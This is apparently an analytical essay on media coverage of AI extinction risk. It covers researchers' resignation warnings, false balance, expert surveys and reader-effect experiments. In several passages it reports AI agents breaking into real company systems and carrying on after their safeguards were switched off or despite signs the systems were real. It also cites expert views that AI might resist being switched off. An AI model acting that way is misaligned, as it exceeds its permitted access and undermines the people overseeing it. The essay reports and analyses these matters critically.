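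His warning concerned future systems that could improve themselves, and he told CBS News that AI is safe for people to use today. AFP reported his view that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A reader who knew only that an insider thought AI could kill us all would have missed his reason and the remedy he suggested.

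Hubinger said he personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, a number that became famous. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to keep superintelligence under control. In a follow-up post, he said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improved themselves.

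Some newsrooms reported Hubinger's estimate correctly, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than" and gave the figure as 10%, though a summary with the article added that current risks were low. Gold and colleagues wrote that Hubinger put the chance "under 10%", the opposite of what he said. He had used the "greater than" symbol, which is easy to misread.

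Some reports also changed the deadline or the speaker. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, has a quotation in its title that combines Coxon's warning with something like Hubinger's time limit. A decade is more than double the time Coxon gave. *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* (Harding), in the conservative Daily Wire, presented the belief as Coxon's own. Coxon does seem to hold it, but the news in his post was that many of his colleagues did.

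A few headlines made the story starker. PBS News Hour ran *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) with a description in which the industry understands the risks but moves ahead anyway, which is a different accusation. Earlier, in June, the Philadelphia television station 6abc published *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, with a headline that added that the company "calls for global freeze on development", but the Anthropic blog post behind it had suggested that companies should consider slowing down or pausing.

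Not all of these errors exaggerated the danger. Two lowered Hubinger's estimate and one gave humanity extra years, so haste explains the errors at least as well as a preference for extreme claims. The omissions are more consistent, because headlines seldom mentioned the low risk from present models or the proposed remedies.

### Six treatments of one resignation

News organisations agreed on the basic facts of Coxon's resignation but built quite different stories around them.

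CBS News focused on the person giving the warning. Its article, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, came from an interview in which Coxon said that the development of AI did not look very different from "Terminator". The article was calmer than its headline, since it opened by stating that AI was safe to use today, but the comparison with a film gave viewers a familiar image.

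The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business, treated the resignation as an industry event. Its article *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* discussed the shock waves the resignation had sent through AI companies and beyond. "Doomsayer" is a loaded word for someone who proposed a temporary ban and gave no odds, because it suggests a man who predicts the end of the world, and most people have learned to ignore such people.

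AP gave more space to the incidents behind the warning. The third paragraph of its story described the summer's break-ins, and a later one reported some people's suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful.

For CNN, Gold and colleagues described Coxon as "a relatively junior researcher" and the latest of many to leave over safety. About half of their report covered policy, including the federal government's efforts to undermine state AI laws and the argument that regulation would mean surrendering to China. They pointed out that China already regulates AI, though not strictly enough to prevent what the researchers feared. This was a good use of a dramatic resignation because it gave readers an issue that elected politicians could decide.

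According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand within an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside hear it as a safety alarm. They would react in much the same way if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Axios did not settle which reading was right, and if Hubinger meant the number literally, the public understood him correctly.

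Bode accused journalists of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone on the planet. Some may have done so, but neither the AP nor the CNN report contains any such claim. Both accurately describe insiders' fears about future systems, whether or not those fears are justified.

### Why the second wave was bigger

Lichtenberg counted at least four similar earlier warnings by more senior people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. AP wrote that they had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

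The argument had hardly changed, so something else must explain the difference. In 2023, Lichtenberg suggests, coverage was mostly about how astonishing AI was, and Hinton's warning had to persuade people on its own merits. By September 2026 many Americans had turned against data centres, and the break-ins had given them an example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg also mentions availability cascades, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the way a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

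This fits the polarisation claim only in part. Catastrophe certainly got the attention. Lambert (2026) complained in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that "some of the most extreme views of risk" had reached the masses, and that "fear sells". But he defined those views as ones that assign a moderate probability to mass extinction. Hubinger's view is extreme in the outcome he fears, but much less so in how likely he thinks it is.

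Conflict also explains less than the critics might expect. Coxon's accusations against two powerful companies created conflict, but the story grew when his former colleagues agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented three researchers as giving the same warning, with no optimist to oppose them. X users had made Coxon famous before most newsrooms wrote about him, so journalists' news values can explain why they followed the story but not how it started.

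Two episodes support only limited conclusions. Both were unusually large, and in an ordinary week the share of AI news about extinction may still be as small as it was in 2022–24. Too much also changed between 2023 and 2026 to attribute the difference in coverage to one cause. AI had become far more capable, its agents had hacked real companies, and data centres had become a political issue. There were no similar events in 2023, so comparing the coverage cannot show whether the press had simply become more sensational.

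### Journalists criticise the coverage

Several journalists thought reporters had not scrutinised Coxon enough. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof. Coxon had not released emails, described a decision in which managers ignored a danger, or named a project that somebody could stop. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

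Forlini still thought people needed to hear from credible insiders, and credited Coxon for what he had given up. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes it unlikely that he was promoting the company, though it has no bearing on whether his prediction is right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, found Coxon's argument more specific than summaries of it suggested. As Stanciuc read him, Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

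Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but criticised their interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's hacking incident. Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked whether that was all he had. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, either. Ball saw the same credulity at the optimistic extreme, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball's complaint was that journalists were poorly equipped to question either kind of prediction, not that they preferred conflict.

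Ball also objected to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have turned the model off if they had been paying attention. On this account, the incident was a failure of corporate security, and calling it "rogue AI" shifts the blame from the company to its software.

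The best reply to these critics is that the break-ins were real, the companies themselves disclosed them, and the people giving the warnings knew the technology well. Hubinger's job was to work on the problem he described. Mitchell's explanation is also incomplete, at least in Anthropic's cases, because a configuration error opened the way to the internet but does not explain why the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real. Reporters were therefore right to connect the warnings to the incidents. However, a model that hacks a company while its operators are not paying attention is still very far from one that kills everybody, and an interviewer should ask how the first would lead to the second.

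Jeff Jarvis, a longtime critic of the press, argued that reporters should have investigated the philosophies of the wealthy people who run AI companies instead of treating those people as experts, according to Downes (2026) in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*. Downes found this overstated and even crude, "but it's not wrong". An investigation of Amodei's beliefs would be worth reading, but it could not establish whether his company can control its models.

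By late September the complaint had shifted to whom readers could trust. Linehan (2026) wrote in The Irish Times, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, described a similar difficulty there in October, in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. After he wrote a sceptical article about who was behind the "existential risk" panic, a friend replied that the risks could still be real despite the strange language of the people warning about them. Marshall agreed, but he was not sure who was a reliable narrator if those people were not. The friend had sent him a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military. Marshall did not understand many of its assumptions about existential risk, but he thought its main advice was sensible: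 make sure that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them, and let public institutions take part in the decision.

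## Does quoting both sides show readers what experts think?

A reporter who cannot tell which expert to believe can quote one from each side and let readers decide. In experiments, people who read two opposed quotes underestimated how much experts agreed, even when they were shown the exact numbers. AI researchers agree much less than climate scientists do, so a story that shows them disagreeing about extinction is accurate. But two quotes from the extremes leave out the views of most researchers, and the truth isn't necessarily halfway between them.

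### The climate precedent

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of false balance, examined news articles about global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 articles and read a sample of 636. In 340 of the sample, the article dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

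In 53 per cent of the 340 articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to global warming and that natural variation explained all of it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. About 6 per cent stressed the doubts, and a similar share presented only the human contribution. The newspapers rarely took the sceptics' side, but they gave a misleading picture of the science by applying a rule of fairness that works well in politics. In 1988 and 1989 most articles had stressed the human contribution. Balance became normal only from 1990, when the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics began appearing regularly in the news.

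Boykoff and Boykoff also classed 78 per cent of 367 articles on what to do about warming as balanced between cautious and urgent action, and considered this balance a bias too. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that the coverage of the science had significant problems, but objected that the study confused scientific findings with judgements about what ought to be done. The objection is fair. Scientists can establish that humans are warming the planet, but the choice between a tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and values, so a newspaper has good reason to report several opinions on it.

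### What opposed quotes do to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested readers, which Boykoff and Boykoff did not do. In one experiment, about 400 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

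Although everyone had the full count, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less on the two statements with a strong consensus. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on how people judged two other statements, on which the economists were divided.

Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with film critics. The differences between the groups were small to moderate, from about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and the largest came when participants had to rate each critic's comment, which ensured they read it. Quotes in a real article may stand out even more against a dry statistic, but Koehler tested neither real articles nor scientific topics. The cause is also uncertain. People may give a dissenter too much weight even when they know why somebody picked the quote, or two opposed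 quotes may make them imagine an evenly divided field.

Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* (2022) reported that false balance can also lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, but that participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed the broader expert consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because such a reminder can reduce the effect of opposed quotes without removing it.

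### How far AI researchers agree

If quoting both sides misleads readers mainly where experts agree, its effect in AI coverage depends on how much AI experts agree. The main source on this is a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a 15 per cent response rate.

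Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause it, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A second group, asked the same question about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent. A third group, asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent. The third group's higher estimates are odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each question, but the wording seems to have affected the answers.

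Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, also reports that answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, even with the lowest and highest twentieth of answers excluded. By contrast, Koehler cites studies in which about 97 per cent of climate scientists accepted that humans cause global warming. No estimate of extinction risk from AI has that much support, so a story that shows researchers disagreeing about the size of the risk doesn't create false balance.

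False balance is still possible on narrower claims. Only about one researcher in 20 gave an answer above 70 per cent, so a reporter who gives half an article to someone who thinks extinction almost certain makes that view seem far more common than it is. It would be just as misleading to imply that researchers are evenly split on whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, because 70 per cent of respondents said it should. Respondents were divided, though, on how fast AI should develop. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress, so an article that quotes both sides on a slowdown fairly reflects what researchers thought in 2023.

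Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists also hides how many of them take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. About 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Sixty-four per cent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A reporter who quotes one researcher's hopes and another's fears could often have got both from the same person.

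Critics have challenged the survey, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One suspicion is that people who already worried about AI were keener to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that only about 10 per cent of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it doesn't show what the 85 per cent who did not respond believe. The survey's 15 per cent response rate was still higher than the 4 per cent of another large survey of AI researchers, from 2025.

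### Newer surveys use different thresholds

AI has advanced a lot since 2023, and researchers' opinions may have changed. The newer surveys are hard to compare with the old one because each covered a different kind of disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a May and June 2026 survey about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience of an event at Harvard, who answered a slightly changed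 version of Grace's question.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
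| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar | Median between 40% and 60% |

A newspaper could print "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe" above a report on either the second or the third row, even though the second describes more than 800 million deaths and the third could describe a financial loss in which nobody dies. The Harvard result probably reflects who goes to an event on AI risk more than the risk itself, and a reporter who looks for sources at such events will meet an unusually worried group.

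The panel also found that experts and superforecasters agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent, and the public only 35 per cent.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined why experts' views differ. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Most respondents were academics, and about 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

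Their opinions tended to form two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risks. In the other, people saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Respondents who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the first view. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Most respondents (63 per cent) had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

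Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people who are already worried read the safety literature. The correlations were modest, there were only about ten safety researchers, and many came from a fellowship in which Field took part. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that alarm comes from a lack of engineering experience.

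The two clusters also overlapped. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120 per cent, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a reporter who needs one voice for each side would have little use for someone who holds both.

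### Two experts in one story

Suppose a newspaper story about extinction from AI quotes two real estimates of the risk. Yann LeCun puts it at about zero. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Readers could not tell from the two quotes how many researchers share each view.

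Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to their first question spanned 19 percentage points, almost certainly from 1 to 20 per cent, since people mostly give round numbers. Kauk's figure of 70 per cent is where the top twentieth of answers begins. If the answers between 20 and 70 per cent were evenly spread, about 13 in 100 respondents gave an answer above 50 per cent, but the published figures guarantee only that the number is between about 5 and 25.

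| Estimate of the risk | Respondents out of 100 | In the story? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | About 25 | Yes, LeCun |
| Between 1% and 20% | About 50 | No |
| Between 20% and 50% | About 12 | No |
| Above 50% | About 13 | Yes, Williams |

The story leaves out about six in ten researchers, including everyone near the median. It also gives the two men equal space, though LeCun's group is about twice the size of Williams's. And Williams's estimate is more extreme than it looks in the table, because it covers only the next three years, and most people would give a lower figure for that period than for all time.

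A story that quotes both sides also leaves out people who think the question is the wrong one. One of Field's respondents wrote that the main misconception about catastrophic risk was to imagine a rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as rising inequality. Respondents can't express that opinion by giving a percentage for extinction. A sentence about how other researchers answered would improve the story, although Koehler's experiments suggest that the two quotes would still influence what readers remember.

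### Is the truth in the middle?

A reader who splits the difference between LeCun and Williams will arrive at 35 per cent. That is seven times the survey's median, and fewer than a quarter of the researchers gave a figure that high. If the newspaper replaced Williams with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99.9 per cent, the midpoint would rise to 50 per cent, and if it chose someone who said 10 per cent, the midpoint would fall to 5. The midpoint therefore depends on whom the reporter calls, and readers can't learn anything about AI from it.

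A better argument for taking the middle position is that the average of many rough guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Grace and colleagues mention this in defence of their survey. But it supports averaging thousands of answers, not two, and the result still depends on which average is used, since the researchers' mean is three times their median. Kauk notes that in an earlier study, the estimates of superforecasters and experts on the subject differed by roughly a factor of ten. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

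Asking a chatbot does not solve this problem. Kauk put Grace's first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers probably reflect what people have written, including the surveys. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus "that does not exist among humans". Such a consensus is the opposite of false balance, and a reporter on a deadline could easily mistake it for a sensible middle view.

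The middle of expert opinion can also be wrong. In 2023, Grace's respondents collectively forecast that AI would take 27 years to be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as those that carry a Millennium Prize. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. People whose forecasts of rapid progress had sounded extreme were closer to the truth than the moderates. That doesn't make them right about extinction, since a machine that proves theorems may be safe, but it shows that a forecast isn't more accurate just because it falls between more extreme ones.

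### Can a small chance justify a big headline?

If an engineer said that a dam above a town had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing this year, the local newspaper would put this on its front page, and nobody would accuse it of ignoring the 99 per cent. The same reasoning applies to AI. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and about three quarters of the researchers in the survey put the chance at 1 per cent or higher. On this view, even the estimates of many relatively unworried experts are a reason to cover extinction prominently, so the case for doing so doesn't depend on the most worried experts being right.

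Critics answer that the engineer's number has a sound basis and the AI researchers' numbers do not, because engineers can study dams that have collapsed, while there are no past cases of superintelligence to study. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. A 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, but if the true chance is a million times smaller, the figure is 400. The same calculation could also be used to demand front-page coverage of any imagined disaster, provided it was large enough.

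Individual experts' figures are even weaker evidence than surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no timeframe, that "doom" may mean either extinction or a permanent loss of power, and that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI develops. According to Klainerman, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent in an interview but gave no timeframe. Readers cannot sensibly compare his figure with Williams's estimate of 70 per cent within three years or Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade.

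Grace agrees that the survey's numbers are rough, but gives two reasons to publish them. First, people used to say that nobody who works on AI worried about extinction, and the survey proved them wrong. Second, governments have to guess, because even a decision not to regulate a technology relies on a forecast, usually one that nobody has written down. Some forecasters also take more care than the word "guess" implies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panel members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first surveys and wrote long explanations of their answers.

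Both sides have a point. Thousands of researchers take the danger seriously, which is a good reason to cover it prominently and examine the arguments for and against it, but not to present "5%" in a headline as if it were a measurement.

### Nuanced and moderate reports

People who complain about polarised coverage often ask for more nuance when they want moderation, meaning a position near the middle or at least a calm tone. A nuanced report explains who believes what, over what period, under what conditions and for what reasons, and its conclusion may still be alarming or dismissive.

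"Experts say AI brings both risks and benefits" is moderate, but readers learn nothing from it. A reporter could instead write that the median expert on one panel puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. The reporter could add that some panel members expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. This version is much more frightening, but readers would learn what the experts disagree about.

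## What does this kind of coverage do to readers' opinions?

Experiments show that news can change readers' opinions, but usually only a little, and not always as critics of AI coverage expect. Americans who read that their country was bitterly divided liked the other party less but took more moderate positions themselves. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more dangerous, without consistently reducing their concern about its present harms. None of these experiments tested the critics' full claim that AI stories at two extremes polarise readers.

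### An article about a divided country

The clearest evidence on conflict coverage comes from American politics. In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2016), Levendusky and Malhotra gave each adult in a nationally representative sample of 1,587 one of three articles to read. The first described ordinary voters as deeply divided, hostile to each other and unwilling to compromise. The second described them as mostly moderate, and the third was about a popular television programme. The researchers wrote the articles themselves but told participants they came from USA Today.

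Participants then gave their opinions on immigration, capital gains tax and one other issue, guessed what typical Democratic and Republican voters would say, and rated the other party. These measures cover all three kinds of polarisation the critics might mean when they say coverage changes readers. The table compares people who read the divided article with those who read the moderate one.

| Kind of polarisation | What the researchers measured | Effect of the divided article |
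|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Gap between the guessed opinions of the two parties' voters | Up about 3.6% |
| Issue | How extreme participants' own opinions were | Down 4.5%, or 0.14 points on a four-point scale |
| Affective | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | Down 3.6 points |

Readers of the divided article thought voters were further apart, felt colder towards the other party and were less comfortable with having close friends from it, but their own opinions were less extreme. All the effects were small, as one might expect from a single article, and the rise in perceived polarisation fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

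Levendusky and Malhotra think readers moderated their opinions because they disliked the people in the article. Like most news stories on polarisation, the divided article described individual voters, and it portrayed them as rude and stubborn. Americans generally like to think of themselves as open-minded, so they may treat such people as examples of what not to believe. A smaller follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Readers of the divided article felt more anger and sadness and less hope about the voters in it, including the one from their own party, though they reacted much more strongly to the one from the other party. They also thought these voters were more typical of their parties and less like themselves.

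If AI coverage works in the same way, viewers who watch a televised row between an investor who wants no safety rules and a campaigner who wants to ban AI might find both guests unreasonable and move towards the centre. They might also think worse of anyone who resembles either guest. The critics would then be right that conflict coverage makes people more hostile, but wrong that it makes their opinions more extreme.

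The comparison with AI has a weakness, though, because Levendusky and Malhotra analysed only people who identified with a party, and such people know who the other side is. Most people who read about AI don't belong to a camp, so they may have no particular group to dislike.

The researchers also can't tell which part of the article caused the harm, because it combined disagreement with rudeness and a refusal to compromise. About a quarter of the newspaper stories on polarisation that they examined contained disparaging remarks about the other party. A polite article about two scientists who disagree might have no such effect. The main comparison is also between two political articles, so some of the difference may come from the moderate article calming its readers. This makes it harder to say how much harm the article about division does by itself, though it isn't a problem for an editor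 choosing between the two kinds of article.

The finding that readers became more moderate is also disputed. Levendusky and Malhotra acknowledge that it seems to conflict with a 2014 study by Ahler, in which people became more extreme when they learned that the electorate was divided. They suggest that Ahler's participants, who had volunteered for political surveys, were more political than most people. Ahler also gave participants the numbers directly rather than in a news article, so they may have tried to conform to what the researcher seemed to expect. Either explanation could be correct, but neither experiment can settle the matter.

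The effect on perceived polarisation has more support. Banks and colleagues found that people shown negative tweets from the 2016 American presidential campaign placed Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton further apart ideologically, even when the tweets contained nothing about policy. By the same logic, a headline in which one AI executive calls another a fearmonger could make their disagreement about safety rules look larger than it is.

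### The example of nanotechnology

People have had opinions about political parties for most of their lives. They know much less about a new technology, so news about it might change their minds more easily, or might lead them to rely on their existing values. Researchers tested both possibilities on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices, when few people knew anything about it.

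Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, varied how a national US survey described the technology. The descriptions consistently affected people's emotions and opinions, but only modestly.

Better articles may not fix polarisation, because even balanced information can divide readers. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), a study of about 1,850 people, Kahan, Braman and colleagues compared people who had read balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits with people who had read none. Those who read the information split according to their values. People who favoured individual freedom and traditional hierarchies became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more likely to think that the risks outweighed the benefits.

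The readers in this experiment polarised because they interpreted the same facts in different ways. What they read had no conflict frame, quotes from extremists or predictions of the end of the world. If the same happens with AI coverage, the public might still divide as it learned more, even if newspapers removed every alarming headline. Critics who blame the style of the coverage would then be wrong about the cause.

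People who said they knew a lot about nanotechnology tended to like it, so many commentators expected that everyone would like it once they knew more. But in the same research, Kahan and colleagues found that people with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely to know about it in the first place. Similarly, a poll showing that people who read a lot about AI are more worried than others wouldn't prove that the articles had worried them, because worried people may read more about AI.

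### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after leading AI researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial that, according to *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already raised the same worry, saying that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories that are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

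In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in the United States in February 2024, the second in the United States and Britain that May, and the third in the United States in June.

The researchers randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, and the fourth read nothing. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely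 these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, they raised it by 0.25 points. The effect was less certain when the researchers used a ten-point scale.

If extinction stories distract people, the same readers should have been less concerned about present harms than the group that read nothing. The table shows how their ratings of present harms differed from that group's. The researchers tested each question in two experiments.

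| Question about present harms | Scale | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would they be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are positive, so people who had read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more concerned about bias and misinformation. The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought the harms would be, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people.

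Most of these numbers could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of 69 tests would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers therefore applied a stricter standard. Only the rise of 0.18 clearly met it, though the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed it.

People also started out much more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe. In every group, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to do so. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, which is a little surprising because the catastrophe would be the end of humanity. Perhaps people find it hard to rate something so large sensibly, or perhaps they rated it as less serious because they thought it unlikely.

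This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying about one danger reduces their worry about another. A post on the discussion site LessWrong that quotes the experiments states the opposite view in its title, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*. The small increases in the table fit that view, but they are too uncertain to prove it.

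Critics can still argue more narrowly that extinction talk takes up limited front-page space and parliamentary committee time. A person can rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them. When Lennard and others call extinction talk a distraction, they are mostly worried about what journalists and politicians do with their time, which a survey of readers can't measure.

Governments' actions after the warnings of 2023 are mixed evidence on whether talk of long-term AI risks distracts from present ones. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, though, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with catastrophic dangers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of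 long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". It may still distract a particular newsroom or ministry.

### Hopeful and gloomy statements about jobs

Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure polarisation, but Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Their experiment, run in October and early November 2024, included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It covered AI, automation and jobs, not extinction, but it is the closest of these studies to the critics' claim because it compared an optimistic account of AI with a pessimistic one.

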